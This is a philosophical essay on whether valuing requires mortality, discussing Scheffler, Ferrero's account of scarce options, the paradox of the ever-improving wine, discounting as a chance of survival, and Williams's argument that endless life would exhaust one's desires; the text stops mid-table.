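The choice between them affects all of Scheffler's arguments for mortality. If time is only a medium, Ana's thousandth afternoon with Ben is worth as much as her tenth, as long as she enjoys it as much. Pain is bad whenever it happens, and a short life limits how much good a person can fit in, but its shortness isn't what makes that good valuable. Someone who already thinks of time this way has little reason to accept that valuing requires a life that ends.

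But someone who rejects the medium view could agree with Scheffler that people's values depend on living through time and still deny that they depend on time running out. His view combines the direction of time with its scarcity, and an endless life would lack only some of the scarcity. If Ana's life were endless, she would still have a past with Ben that she could not change and a future with him that she could affect.

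### Valuing through time

Scheffler (2025), in *One Life to Lead*, says much more about the direction of time. He argues that people lead good lives by engaging with the world and with their attachments rather than trying to rise above them. One of the main views he opposes is temporal neutrality, which holds that the timing of good and bad events in a life makes no difference in itself.

Derek Parfit defended this view with an example that Thomas Nagel describes in the *London Review of Books* review of *One Life to Lead*. Most people would rather have had two hours of pain yesterday than have one hour of pain tomorrow. Parfit thought this irrational, because two hours of pain are worse than one. Scheffler replies that different attitudes are appropriate because people can do something about future pain, or at least prepare for it, but can only be glad that past pain is over. Martin (2026),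 in *All in good time*, agrees that Parfit was wrong but suggests more fundamental reasons than those that arise from people's relationships.

Scheffler also asks why grief should fade when the person who died is still dead. He answers that grief interrupts ordinary life. The mourner's reasons for getting on with her life never went away, and they gradually prevail. Gratitude does not interrupt life, so there is no similar reason for it to fade.

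None of this requires the mourner to be mortal. If Ben died and Ana lived for ever, she could still grieve for him and slowly return to her work for the reasons Scheffler gives, and she would still prefer her migraine to be over.

Scheffler now describes valuing as selective, but this does not help his argument from priorities, because valuing would be selective even in an endless life. On his new account, people can recognise the worth of any number of things but can value only some of them, since valuing takes emotional investment. If Ana lived forever, she could get to know everyone in her town over the centuries, but she could be close to only a few of them at once, because her attention at any one time would still be limited.

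Some of Scheffler's cases do depend on a limit. The economist Tyler Cowen mentions one in *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler's stance on time neutrality* (Marginal Revolution, 2025). A writer who will produce six good books may care how many of them are still to come. If Ana translated a book every ten years for ever, she would always have as many ahead of her as at the start, so she could never worry that most of her work was behind her. An immortal with only six good books in her could worry about that, but her problem would be a shortage of ideas rather than time.

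## Is it death that matters, or choices that close off other choices?

Luca Ferrero agrees with Scheffler that deliberation, regret and priorities depend on a limit, but he denies that the limit is death. Ferrero argues that people deliberate because taking one option often means losing another for good, and that this could keep happening to someone who never died. He is arguing against what he calls the reconciliatory strategy, which tries to console people for being mortal by showing that the wish for endless life makes no sense. If he can describe an endless life in which people would still have to choose, the wish does make sense.

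### A garden of forking paths

Ferrero pictures a life as a path through the situations a person could in principle be in. The path forks whenever she has a choice, and each branch leads to different people, experiences, successes and failures. Some situations are out of her reach from the start, and others become unreachable when she takes a branch that leads away from them. If Ana turns down a job in Lisbon and the firm gives it to someone else, she can still move to Lisbon later, but she can't have that job with those colleagues.

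Ferrero uses "permanent opportunity cost" to mean whatever Ana can never have again because it was in a branch she rejected. The cost of changing her mind, such as paying for a second removal van, becomes permanent only if it leaves her unable to afford something else. The lost branch must also be irreplaceable. If two identical buses go to the station and Ana is in no hurry, she loses nothing by missing the first. Opportunities are structurally scarce when a choice permanently closes at least one irreplaceable branch.

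In the actual world, Ferrero adds, choices close off large parts of the lives we could have led, and the effects accumulate. If Ana studied languages instead of medicine at eighteen, she gave up a place at medical school and, by fifty, also the patients and colleagues she would have had as a doctor. She can regret these losses even if languages were the right choice.

### When every option stays open

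The opposite condition is structural abundance, which requires three things:

1. Choosing one option costs nothing for good, because the others are equivalent to it or will be available again.
2. Mistakes and delays do no lasting harm.
3. The person has the ability and the time to go through all the options in any order, even after mistakes and delays.

Structural abundance doesn't depend on how many options a person has or how good they are. Someone with two bad options that both stay open has it, while someone who can have only one of a thousand good careers does not.

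A person in structural abundance would still have to do some things before others, as a baker has to knead dough before baking it. Ferrero thinks little else of planning would remain. Nothing would be urgent and no mistake would be irreparable. She would gain nothing by being first, since whatever the first person gets would still be available to everyone else. He concludes that such a life would not contain deliberation, achievement or regret as people know them.

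### Four lives

Suppose Ana wants to sail round the coast, catalogue a library and learn Georgian. Each takes a year, all three will always be possible, and none is worth doing twice. If she has exactly ten years left, she can schedule them, one per year, in 720 ways (10 × 9 × 8), and every schedule lets her do everything she wants to do.

Now suppose she wants to learn glassmaking and bell-founding instead. Both crafts are secret, and each has a single master who will never die. Each apprenticeship takes a year, and neither master accepts anyone who has trained with the other.

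| | All three pursuits stay open | Each apprenticeship closes the other for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has ten years left | She does all three and has seven years to spare. She chooses only the order. | She has time for both crafts but can learn only one. She faces a real choice. |
| Ana will live for ever | She does all three and has endless time to spare. She chooses only the order. | She can learn only one craft, however long she lives. She faces a real choice. |

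Whether Ana faces a real choice depends on which options stay open, not on whether she is mortal. Mortality is neither sufficient nor necessary for scarcity, since she will die without ever having had to give up one of the three pursuits, and she would have to work out which of the two crafts matters more to her even if she lived forever.

Only the claim about necessity counts against Scheffler. It is also the more useful of the two claims, because few actual people could be in the position of the mortal Ana with three pursuits, who knows when she will die. If she instead had a one-in-twenty chance of dying each year, she would have an 86 per cent chance of finishing all three pursuits by starting now, and a 60 per cent chance if she first put them off for seven years, so delay would do lasting harm. Even with a known date of death, she would have to give up a pursuit if she wasted more than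 seven years.

The example also assumes that nothing is worth repeating, but much of what people value is, such as an afternoon with a friend. Ferrero accepts that time is scarce for anyone who will die before the repetitions stop being worthwhile. But he suspects that losing some of these repetitions, which he calls "encores", differs in kind from losing a branch, because choosing between repeatable activities doesn't rule any of them out. He leaves the question for another occasion. I think he is right if Ana's afternoons never run out, but not if she has only ten to divide between Ben and her translation.

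So death is a very common cause of scarcity, and Ferrero says it is usually enough on its own. His wording is inconsistent, since he writes that finitude entails scarcity and soon afterwards that time can be finite without being scarce. His argument depends on the later statement.

### Scarce time in a life without end

Niko Kolodny had already separated scarce time from a finite life in "That I Should Die and Others Live", a comment published with Scheffler's lectures in 2013. Ferrero credits him with the point that time can be scarce in an endless life, and that scarce time alone could produce many of the features Scheffler traces to mortality. In a sentence Greene quotes, Kolodny distinguishes awareness of scarcity, of scarce time and of one's own mortality. He allows that valuing may require one of the first two but denies that it requires awareness of mortality, citing small children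 as evidence.

Following Kolodny, Oskam and Buben give the example of someone who wants to be the world's greatest hot-dog eater. Even if she will live for ever, she has to do it while hot-dog-eating contests still exist. Ferrero amends this by arguing that her time is scarce only because the opportunity is. Ana's apprenticeships support him, because she can't take both even though both masters will wait as long as she likes.

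According to a reader's 2014 summary of his chapter, Kolodny thought Scheffler's arguments might show at most that immortals would not necessarily have human values, which is much weaker than showing that they would have none. He also held that people can regret not being able to have something even if the idea of it is incoherent, so the wish for immortality could survive even if Scheffler were right. Ferrero takes on a harder task by tying the regret to a life that can be coherently conceived.

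### Regret without death

Connie Rosati's "Mortality, Agency, and Regret" (2007) connects scarcity with regret. According to Richael's *Immortality and Regret* (2023), Rosati holds that a person always has several desires competing for her time, and by satisfying one she may have to dismiss another and come to regret it. Some opportunities, such as the chance to have a child, also last for only part of a life. Rosati calls this "a kind of mortality that arises repeatedly within a life". Ferrero quotes the phrase but objects that it blurs the distinction he is trying to draw. The fertility example supports his objection, because an immortal who could have children only between the ages of twenty and forty-five would face the same deadline as a mortal, without any part of her dying.

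Rosati also holds that to be an agent, or govern herself, a person must be able to imagine doing something other than what she does. Ferrero relates this to his claim that people understand what they have done partly by comparing it with what they gave up. But imagining an alternative doesn't require giving it up. Ana can imagine learning Georgian before she goes sailing, even though she will do both. So Rosati's principle requires that there be alternatives, but it doesn't require that any of them close.

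Richael imagines an immortal who regrets not having met her best friend ten years earlier. Richael argues that she has lost something even if both live for ever and their time together is infinite either way, because at any date the two will have had ten fewer years together than they could have had. This shows at most that immortals could regret a delay. Ana's regret about bell-founding does not depend on this argument, because she will never cast a bell.

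### Does every option come back?

Some philosophers think that endless time would reopen the options a choice had closed off. Danaher, in the IEET essay, says that people who lived for ever would always have another chance. In an article by the John Templeton Foundation, the philosopher Dean Rickles says that choices have meaning only if people sacrifice other possibilities, and infers that limitless time would make their options effectively limitless. Rickles shares Ferrero's premise but draws the opposite conclusion. The underlying idea appears in Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Immortal", where the immortals know that "in an infinite period of time, all things happen to all men".

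If Borges is right, the glassmaker will one day relax his rule, and Ana will learn both crafts. Ferrero replies that those who equate immortality with abundance assume this without arguing for it. In infinite time, every combination of events might eventually occur, or the same cycle might repeat forever. But a life might also keep moving forward while some options close for good. Ferrero needs only this last possibility, and infinite time doesn't rule it out.

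He is right that, logically, endless time does not guarantee that every option returns. Someone who counts upwards from one for ever never gets back to one, and if she counts only even numbers she never reaches three. Whether a closed option reopens depends on the odds. If the glassmaker has a fixed chance of lifting his rule each century, he is certain to lift it eventually. But if the chance starts small and halves every century, he will probably never lift it, just as Ana would probably never die if her yearly risk of dying started small and kept halving. Anyone who says that every option returns has to show that the odds never shrink like this.

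Some losses would remain even if every rule changed. If Ana breaks a promise to Ben, she can never again be a friend who has always kept her word. *Agent-Regret, Finitude, and the Irrevocability of the Past* (2024) starts from Bernard Williams's remark that people can feel one important kind of regret only towards their own past actions, which by their nature cannot be repeated. Harmless actions can't be repeated either. In *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered*, Tsuruta argues that Borges and others confuse endless life with eternal recurrence. Immanuel Kant took the same walk at the same time every day, but Tsuruta notes that the wind, the flowers and his thoughts must have been different each time.

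This supports Ferrero, but it also exposes a weakness in his definition, which counts the loss of any irreplaceable option, even one that nobody would want. If the wind on one particular walk counts as irreplaceable, every choice closes off something for good and nobody ever has structural abundance. Scarcity gives Ana a reason to deliberate only if she would lose something worth having, so bell-founding must already seem worthwhile to her for its loss to matter.

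Even an option that did return might return too late. Ferrero argues elsewhere in the paper that people try to make their commitments fit together only over a limited stretch of time around the present, which moves along with them. They know too little about what they will care about in the remote future to make definite plans for it. If the bell-founder relents after a million years, Ana may have lost interest in bells long before. For Ana as she chooses today, that is hardly different from his never relenting. This argument would help Ferrero against those who expect every option to return, though he doesn't use it there. But it also counts against his suggestion that regret can keep growing, since Ana could outgrow her regrets too.

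### Do the options run out?

An endless life might also end up with too few options. The philosopher Aaron Smuts argued that immortals with fixed abilities would eventually run out of things to accomplish and be left with a limited set of activities, all always available. Ferrero calls this the "end of history" scenario. He asks why immortals should have fixed abilities, and why people with fixed abilities could not pursue some projects indefinitely. He also notes that even if history did end this way, the immortals would have had real choices until then.

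On his own picture, endless scarcity requires an endless supply of new options. If Ana only ever had a thousand options, and each real choice closed at least one of them for good, she could make at most 999 such choices before she had nothing left to choose between. Big Questions Online's *How Does a Belief in Immortality Affect the Way We Live Now?* (2014) suggests where new options might come from. It criticises those who think of projects as books in a library that an immortal could finish, and points out that there will always be new books to read. As long as other people keep writing, inventing things and starting quarrels, Ana may keep having to choose. An endless life neither guarantees nor prevents a supply of new options.

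### What Ferrero leaves unproved

Ferrero presents the endless life he describes as a conjecture about what is conceivable. He does not claim that the actual universe has infinite time or would keep supplying new paths. Nor does he show that such a life would be good. The scarce options might all be terrible, and choosing between them would then cause endless suffering. He is also cautious about the common suggestion that friendship and art are inexhaustible, because people know these goods only from finite lives. He suspects that someone who could choose between a mortal and an immortal life could reasonably choose the mortal one, and that she would have reason to regret whichever she gave up.

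Ferrero's claim that deliberation requires scarcity has less support than his claim that it doesn't require death. He says it is easy to see that deliberation makes sense only when opportunities are scarce. But if Ana's three pursuits always stayed open, she could still ask whether Georgian is worth learning at all, and decide that it isn't. He also holds that pain, disappointment and betrayal are losses in their simplest form whether or not opportunities are scarce. Someone who can suffer these losses already has things that matter to her, even if she never has to give up one for another.

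Ferrero also allows that agency might require something besides scarcity. Christine Korsgaard argues that a rational agent has to keep holding herself together against impulses that pull her apart. If Korsgaard is right, an agent must always be able to fail at this, perhaps irreparably, and so stop existing as an agent, though she need not ever fail. Ferrero says that people could accept this risk as part of being an agent, but could still reasonably lament the risk of fatal accidents.

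Scheffler could narrow his claim to human beings. People are organisms as well as agents, and Ferrero grants that some of what they cherish may depend on having the kind of body that dies. He thinks they can accept this and still feel what he calls cosmic regret, the regret that the universe does not allow agents like them to go on choosing forever. He doesn't expect this regret to lead to despair, because a universe that allowed such a life would be very unlike this one.

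## Would an agent with endless time have any reason to act now?

An immortal Ana who could learn glassmaking or bell-founding, but never both, would have to decide which craft matters more to her, but not this year, since both masters will wait. So the scarcity of opportunities that Ferrero describes gives her a reason to choose, but no reason to choose soon. Hägglund thinks that someone with endless time would never have a reason to do one thing sooner than another. Decision theorists and economists have described a worse situation, in which she would have a reason to wait every time she considered acting.

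### A wine that never stops improving

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which "continues to get better forever", and asked when one should drink it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the passage.

Suppose Ana has a bottle of wine that would be worth 2 − 1/(*t* + 1) to her if she opened it after *t* years. It would be worth 1 today, 1.5 in a year and 1.99 in ninety-nine years, but it would never reach 2. Suppose also that Ana is certain to live for ever, that nothing can happen to the bottle, and that she doesn't mind when she drinks it. Whichever year she picks, the next would be better, so there is no best year. If she waits whenever waiting is better than drinking, she never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it today.

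The problem arises only for a good that Ana can enjoy once and that keeps improving. Her translation could be such a good, if she can publish it only once and each revision makes it better. Her friendship with Ben is not, because spending an afternoon with him today doesn't use up tomorrow's. If she put him off, she would only lose time with him, and Richael's immortal regrets that kind of delay.

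Suppose Ana, who will live for ever, sees Ben every second afternoon, starting today, and then adds one visit tomorrow. Her life is now better on one day and worse on none. Yet it still contains infinitely many afternoons with Ben and infinitely many without him, so it is the old life with its days in a different order. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) uses a sequence like this to show that two attractive principles conflict. One says that a life is improved if some days get better and none get worse, and the other says that the order of days never matters, even when infinitely many change places. It seems more plausible to give up the second principle, and then Ana has a reason to see Ben tomorrow that depends on neither death nor impatience.

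### The splurge that nobody takes

The economist Tjalling Koopmans found the same difficulty in the 1960s when he asked how much a society should save if its planner cares as much about future people as about present ones. *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Shiell 2005) explains that the planner can have people consume less now, build up capital such as machines and buildings, and run it down later in one splurge. If the population grows steadily and everyone counts equally, a later splurge benefits more people, so delaying a little longer is always better. In the limit, society saves everything and nobody ever gets the splurge. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

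Indifference to delay is not enough to produce the paradox. Koopmans also showed that, even with an endless future and no preference for earlier benefits, a best plan exists if the planner gives each period the same weight regardless of its population. The planner then has less incentive to save, because a later splurge doesn't count for more when more people are alive. Shiell's own solution keeps the equal weighting of people but excludes plans in which consumption ever falls. This rules out splurges, since consumption falls when they end, so the planner would have no reason to save for one.

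### Choosing a year when no year is best

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss a similar case in which God lets a person choose any finite lifespan. No choice is best, but if there is a ceiling on how good the outcome can be, they think the person should pick a large number. Ana's wine has such a ceiling, and choosing year 99 gets her within 0.01 of it. If the wine's worth had no ceiling, they could only rank the years, each above the one before.

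But choosing year 99 doesn't get the bottle opened, because when that year comes, Ana will see that year 100 would be better. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that a resolution doesn't help in this kind of case, because she will have a good reason to break it, and that she needs a way to bind herself. She could give Ben the bottle and have him promise to open it in year 99 whatever she says then. On their view, someone who cannot bind herself may end up with nothing even though none of her choices was irrational.

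The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether Ana could aim for a good enough result instead of the best one. If she regards 1.9 as good enough, she may open the bottle in year 9. But she may also wait, since she could still get at least 1.9 later, and the same is true every year after that. The encyclopedia's solution is to judge whole strategies instead of single choices. Never opening the bottle is a bad strategy, even if each postponement looks harmless on its own. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this kind of solution because people make decisions one at a time. If waiting is better this year, they think that calling Ana's pattern of choices irrational gives her no reason to open the bottle now.

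### What a risk of dying changes

Now suppose Ana might die before she opens the bottle, in which case she gets nothing. The expected worth of planning to open it in a given year is its worth that year multiplied by her chance of still being alive.

| Year opened | Worth of the wine | Expected worth if her yearly chance of survival is 0.8 | Expected worth if it is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
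| 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 × 1.5 = **1.2** | 0.99 × 1.5 = 1.485 |
| 2 | 1.6667 | 0.64 × 1.6667 = 1.0667 | 0.9801 × 1.6667 = 1.6335 |
| 5 | 1.8333 | 0.3277 × 1.8333 = 0.6007 | 0.9510 × 1.8333 = 1.7435 |
| 6 | 1.8571 | 0.2621 × 1.8571 = 0.4868 | 0.9415 × 1.8571 = **1.7485** |
| 7 | 1.875 | 0.2097 × 1.875 = 0.3932 | 0.9321 × 1.875 = 1.7476 |

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives the general rule that one should wait as long as the reward grows faster than one discounts it for delay. An agent with a bottle of wine that improves with age should open it after one year if her chance of surviving each year is 0.8, and after six if it is 0.99. At 0.99, the wine has to improve by about 1.01 per cent to make another year's wait worthwhile. It improves by 1.3 per cent between years 5 and 6, but by only 0.96 per cent between years 6 and 7.

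A risk of dying solves the problem here only because the wine improves more and more slowly. If it improved by 2 per cent every year, then even with a 1 per cent yearly risk of death, its expected worth would rise by a factor of 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01, with each year of waiting. Ana would always have a reason to wait, and if she kept waiting she would be certain to die eventually with the bottle unopened. She would be sure to have a reason to open it only if she knew a date beyond which she could not live.

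### A discount factor as a chance of survival

Economists and computer scientists often evaluate a series of rewards by a discounted sum. If the rewards are *r*₀ now, *r*₁ after one step, *r*₂ after two steps and so on, the sum is

*r*₀ + *g r*₁ + *g*² *r*₂ + *g*³ *r*₃ + …

where *g*, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward three steps away counts for *g*³ of its full worth.

Suppose instead that Ana counts every reward at its full worth but has a chance *g* of surviving each step. She receives *r*₃ only if she survives three steps, which has probability *g*³. So her expected total equals the discounted sum. Menahem Yaari (1965) applied this idea to consumers in "Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer", where people discount later consumption because they might die first. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in "Examining average and discounted reward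 optimality criteria in reinforcement learning", state the result for any ending that is equally likely at every step and doesn't depend on what the agent does, such as someone switching off a robot.

If Ana is alive at the first step, the number of steps she can expect to live is 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *g*). This is 5 steps when *g* is 0.8 and 100 steps when it is 0.99. Her expected remaining time doesn't shrink as she survives, so after a thousand steps at 0.99 she can still expect another hundred. A constant discount factor therefore corresponds to a being that can be killed but doesn't age.

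The same factor can describe other situations. Tannira and Bettencourt include the agent's death, the perishability of the reward and impatience among the causes of discounting. A factor of 0.99 could mean that Ana has a one in a hundred chance of dying each year, or that she is immortal and the bottle has a one in a hundred chance of breaking each year. It could also mean that neither is at risk, and she values the wine 1 per cent less for each year she has to wait. In all three cases she should open it in year 6.

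### Could impatience replace death?

Greene thinks Scheffler and Wollheim mistakenly assume that immortals would be indifferent to when things happen. Actual people tend to have a near bias, meaning that they prefer good experiences to come sooner and bad ones later, and Greene sees no reason why immortals should lose it. A near-biased immortal would have to weigh small pleasures soon against greater ones later, and so would have to consider how much she wanted each. Greene adds that if she gave no weight to anything more than a thousand years away, her framework for making decisions would be like that of someone who expected to live another thousand years.

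Some evidence suggests that impatience doesn't come mainly from death. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those measured in people and animals. The measured rates reflect poverty, uncertainty and expectations about how a reward will grow, as well as near bias. But if most human impatience has causes other than death, an agent with endless time might still be impatient.

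Greene's comparison with a thousand-year life is less convincing. A mortal with a thousand years left has 999 left a year later, but the near-biased immortal's horizon moves forward with her. Suppose she gives full weight to the next thousand years and none to anything later. Today she will plan to open the ever-better wine in year 1000, next year she will plan to open it in year 1001, and she will never drink it. A constant discount factor avoids this, because an immortal with a discount factor of 0.99 a year will still think year 6 is the best time to open the wine when year 6 comes.

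Near bias would also make some postponement worse. If Ana needs dental treatment that is equally unpleasant whenever she has it, and delay does no other harm, then next year's treatment always seems 1 per cent less bad than today's, so she would put it off for ever. But many people choose to get unpleasant things over with, which Tannira and Bettencourt attribute to the dread people would feel while waiting.

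A more basic objection is that near bias is irrational. On this view, a pleasure is no better just for coming sooner, so a person who chooses a smaller pleasure because it comes sooner ends up with less. If so, Scheffler could say that any values that depend on near bias are suspect too.

Greene replies that things other than near bias can make time scarce. He imagines someone who lives an ordinary life and then, instead of dying, retires for ever to a machine that gives her pleasant simulated experiences. If what she does outside the machine matters more, she has a reason to do it before she goes in. Scheffler could answer that this only replaces death with another ending, since the part of her life that matters is still finite. But death would no longer be what gave her a reason to hurry.

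His other reply is that the usual arguments against near bias concern human lives and do not consider what an endless life would require. An endless life can cause problems for someone who doesn't care about delay, and he counts Koopmans's paradox among the most serious. He says a slight near bias would avoid these problems. Greene thinks this is one of the best arguments that a very limited near bias can be rational, but says it would not justify the much stronger bias people actually have.

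The faster the good improves, the stronger the bias has to be. A discount factor of 0.99 is enough for Ana's original bottle, but not for one that improves by 2 per cent a year. The argument also shows only that an immortal with such a bottle would be better off with a near bias, not that a pleasure is better for being near. If Ana could bind herself to a date, as Arntzenius and colleagues suggest, she could avoid the paradox without changing how she values anything.

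### Is discounting only a mathematical convenience?

Discounted sums are also common in reinforcement learning, a way of training software agents by giving them numerical rewards. In *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), Shakeri, a data scientist, interprets machine learning through Heidegger's philosophy. He says that the purpose of this discounting is to make an infinite sum finite, and that it has nothing to do with mortality. He concludes that the agent, which in effect has "infinite lives", "calculates without stakes".

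Discounting does make such sums finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it adds up to 100. Dewanto and Gallagher call a discount factor artificial when programmers introduce it for reasons such as keeping sums finite, as opposed to when discounting is part of the situation, for instance because money loses value or the agent may break down at random. So Shakeri is right about many uses of discounting but not all.

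Even an artificial discount factor affects what an agent does. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 after a hundred steps. With a factor of 0.99, the later reward counts for about 0.73, so the agent takes the 1 now. With a factor of 0.999, it counts for about 1.81, so the agent waits. A programmer who picks 0.99 only to make the sum of future rewards finite still gets an agent that chooses as if it had a 1% chance of ending at each step.

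Dewanto and Gallagher favour maximising the average reward per step over the long run, which needs no discounting. This suits an agent whose rewards keep coming, but it gives Ana no reason to drink her wine now. A single bottle adds nothing to the average of an endless life, whether she drinks it today, in a million years or never.

They also point out that in a situation with finitely many states and actions, some way of behaving remains best for every discount factor close enough to 1, so a very patient agent doesn't keep changing its plan as it becomes more patient. Pollock's bottle is different because it is in a new and better state every year. So the postponement problem in its pure form needs endless improvements as well as endless time.

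### The same choices with different things at stake

If an agent whose life might end and an impatient agent who will last forever calculate the same sum, Shakeri cannot infer from the purpose of the discount factor that only one of them has anything at stake. Suppose a programmer sets the discount factor to 0.99 for convenience and later learns that the machine running the agent has a one in a hundred chance of failing permanently at each step. The agent's calculation does not have to change. Any difference in what the agent has at stake must come from something other than the formula, whether or not the end of a training episode counts as a death.

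An impatient immortal has as much reason to open the bottle in year 6 as a patient mortal does. This supports Greene on urgency, because it shows that death isn't the only thing that can make it reasonable to act by a certain time. But the mortal has about a 6 per cent chance of dying before year 6 and never tasting the wine, while the immortal is certain to taste it. Hägglund ties caring to the possibility of loss, so he could accept the arithmetic and still say that only the mortal meets his condition for caring.

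A constant discount factor also leaves out the care people take to avoid dying. Dewanto and Gallagher note that it may misrepresent endings that depend on what the agent does. If giving up motorcycling would raise Ana's yearly chance of survival from 0.99 to 0.999, her expected life would go from 100 years to 1,000, and she would have a strong reason to consider it. The impatient immortal has no such reason to be careful, because nothing she does can make her safer.

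In both cases, discounting applies to a worth the wine already has. If the bottle held vinegar that Ana had no use for, its worth would be 0 in every year, and multiplying 0 by 0.8 or 0.99 still gives 0. The risk of dying, or her impatience, can explain when she opens a good bottle, but not why she wanted the wine.

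## Would an endless life use up everything a person cares about?

Waiting to open her wine makes sense for Ana only if she will still want it when she opens it, however long she keeps it. Bernard Williams, in "The Makropulos Case", allowed that a person could care about many things for centuries, but argued that anyone who lived long enough would eventually stop wanting anything strongly enough to go on living for it. Hägglund and Scheffler argue that someone who was bound to live for ever could not have values as people know them.

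Williams takes his example from a play by Karel Čapek, which Leoš Janáček made into an opera. Elina Makropulos, a celebrated singer, has taken an elixir that has kept her at 42 for three hundred years. Another dose would give her three hundred more, but nothing interests her now, and she refuses it. Williams explains that she had already been through every kind of experience that could mean anything to a woman of her age and character.

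### Reasons to go on living

Williams distinguishes two kinds of desire. A conditional desire assumes that the person will be alive. Greene's example is dental treatment. Ana may want treatment next week if she is going to be alive, but she would hardly stay alive for the sake of it. A categorical desire gives her a reason to be alive at all. If she were seriously ill and chose a painful treatment so that she could finish her translation, her desire to finish it would be categorical. Williams argued that some desires must be categorical because a person can rationally consider suicide and decide against it, and she can't base that decision on a desire that assumes she will go on living.

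Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, notes that Williams expected people to have a set of such desires, so that life would lose its meaning only if they lost most of them. Williams also doubted that the bare wish to stay alive was enough, because he thought it had to rest on a desire for something else. Connie Rosati has pointed out that the two kinds of desire can have the same object. Ana might want to finish the translation if she is going to be around anyway, or she might want to be around so that she can finish it.

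The distinction allows Williams to say that death is usually bad and that endless life would be bad too. A person dies too early if she still has categorical desires, and too late if she has outlived them all.

### The dilemma

Williams sets two conditions for wanting to live forever. For Ana to want it, the person who survives must be Ana, and that person's life must offer some hope of fulfilling the aims Ana has now. He thinks nobody could meet both conditions indefinitely. If Ana's character stays the same, only so many things will ever appeal to her, and she will eventually have done them all. If her character changes enough for new things to appeal to her, the woman who enjoys them in ten thousand years may care about nothing that Ana now wants to live for.

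This is an argument that valuing would stop, so it supports at most the psychological version of the claim that valuing requires a limited life. It also doesn't depend on life being endless. Suppose two hundred pursuits could hold Ana's interest for five years each, so that she would run out after a thousand years. She would get through only twelve of them in a sixty-year life, but if she lived for twelve hundred years, she would spend the last two hundred with nothing to live for, even though she was mortal. Elina is also a mortal with a very long life, because her elixir wears off.

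Aaron Smuts objects that Williams overlooked something ordinary, which is that people keep replacing old desires with new ones. Gorman defends Williams by attributing three claims to him:

1. Someone with no categorical desires left becomes permanently and intolerably bored, and has no reason to live.
2. Every categorical desire runs out in a finite time.
3. Each person can genuinely take up only finitely many of them.

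Williams needs both the second and third claims. If even one desire lasted forever, or if new ones kept coming, Ana would always have a reason to go on.

Gorman defends the third claim by arguing that people can't take an interest in just anything, because they come to new interests from the ones they already have. If Ana had exhausted hers and took up beekeeping only because she needed a reason to live, bees would interest her only as a means, the way a seat on a plane interests someone who wants to get to London. Williams called this kind of distance from one's own projects alienation. Character, in Williams's sense, therefore has to limit Ana to a finite list of pursuits. Ruling out a few would not be enough, because an infinite list with a few items removed is still infinite.

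Gorman presents this limit as Williams's view of human psychology, and there is little evidence for it. One interest often leads to another that nobody could have predicted. Ana might take up bell-founding after reading a Georgian poem about a bell, and she couldn't have listed bells among her possible interests before she learned Georgian.

### Changing without becoming someone else

Such a chain of interests might eventually take Ana a long way from her present character, which brings back the other half of the dilemma. In a passage that Gorman quotes, Williams concedes that a person whose future lies "over the horizon of his interest" might recapture an interest in it if he could see the steps that led there. Ana may not care about bells now, but she can understand how someone who loved Georgian poetry came to care about them.

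Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, also doubts that being the same person depends on keeping the same categorical desires. He cites experiments in which Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people to imagine meeting an acquaintance they had last seen forty years earlier, when he was 25. People were more likely to call him a different person if his moral traits had changed, for instance if he no longer minded others' suffering, than if his memory, personality or preferences had. Although these judgements don't settle what identity is, they suggest that Ana could go through many changes like the one from translation to bells and still seem to others to be Ana, as long as she stayed kind.

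The psychologist Edelman (2018) describes a related tension in *Identity, Immortality, Happiness*. An agent in a changing world has to learn from the past to predict the future, and a drive to seek novelty helps it learn. Because its remembered experience makes up much of its identity, it is constantly driven to expand that identity. Adding to an identity need not destroy it, though someone with a finite memory would have to lose some older parts.

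### Pleasures that come back

John Martin Fischer argues against the claim that every desire runs out. According to the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020), he distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures, which a person doesn't want to repeat, from repeatable ones. Ana might read her work aloud in public once, to prove to herself that she can, and never want to do it again. Listening to music is a repeatable pleasure. She would tire of a sonata if she listened to it all day, but Fischer sees no reason she would tire of it permanently if she spaced it out among other pleasures.

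But repeatable pleasures may not give a person a reason to live. Mitchell-Yellin, who has defended them together with Fischer, lists a fine meal as an example of something people want on condition that they are alive. Ana could enjoy a good dinner every week for ever without the next dinner being a reason to live. Gorman also objects that boredom is a response to a lack of interest, not a lack of pleasure. On Gorman's account, people care about a thing by attending to it, assessing it and deciding how to deal with it, and they become bored when they have no new way of doing so. A favourite film is no worse on the hundredth viewing, but it may bore a viewer who has no new way to attend to it or assess it.

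Gorman nevertheless thinks that some categorical desires never have to run out. A painter who wants to paint her best picture yet can satisfy that desire and immediately have it again. Someone who wants to do one good deed a day will find different things to do, because people's needs keep changing. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works, which may be another such desire.

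The painter is the weakest of the three examples. Each of Ana's translations could be better than the last, but if the improvements shrank as those of her wine do, she would soon be unable to notice them. Gorman answers that mortals may be poor judges of how far someone could improve with unlimited time. The good deeds don't depend on improvement. Greene makes a similar suggestion about immortals who live among mortals and devote themselves to helping them. The work would not run out as long as new people kept being born with troubles of their own.

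### Kinds of boredom

Williams's first claim is about boredom. In *Immortality without boredom*, Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009) deny that he has shown boredom to be unavoidable. They distinguish situational boredom, a response to particular circumstances, from habitual boredom, a lasting lack of interest. Repetition can easily explain situational boredom, but it less obviously explains habitual boredom, since many people who are bored with life have done very little.

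Gorman divides boredom in two ways, by whether it concerns one thing or everything and by whether it passes.

| | It passes | It never passes |
|---|---|---|
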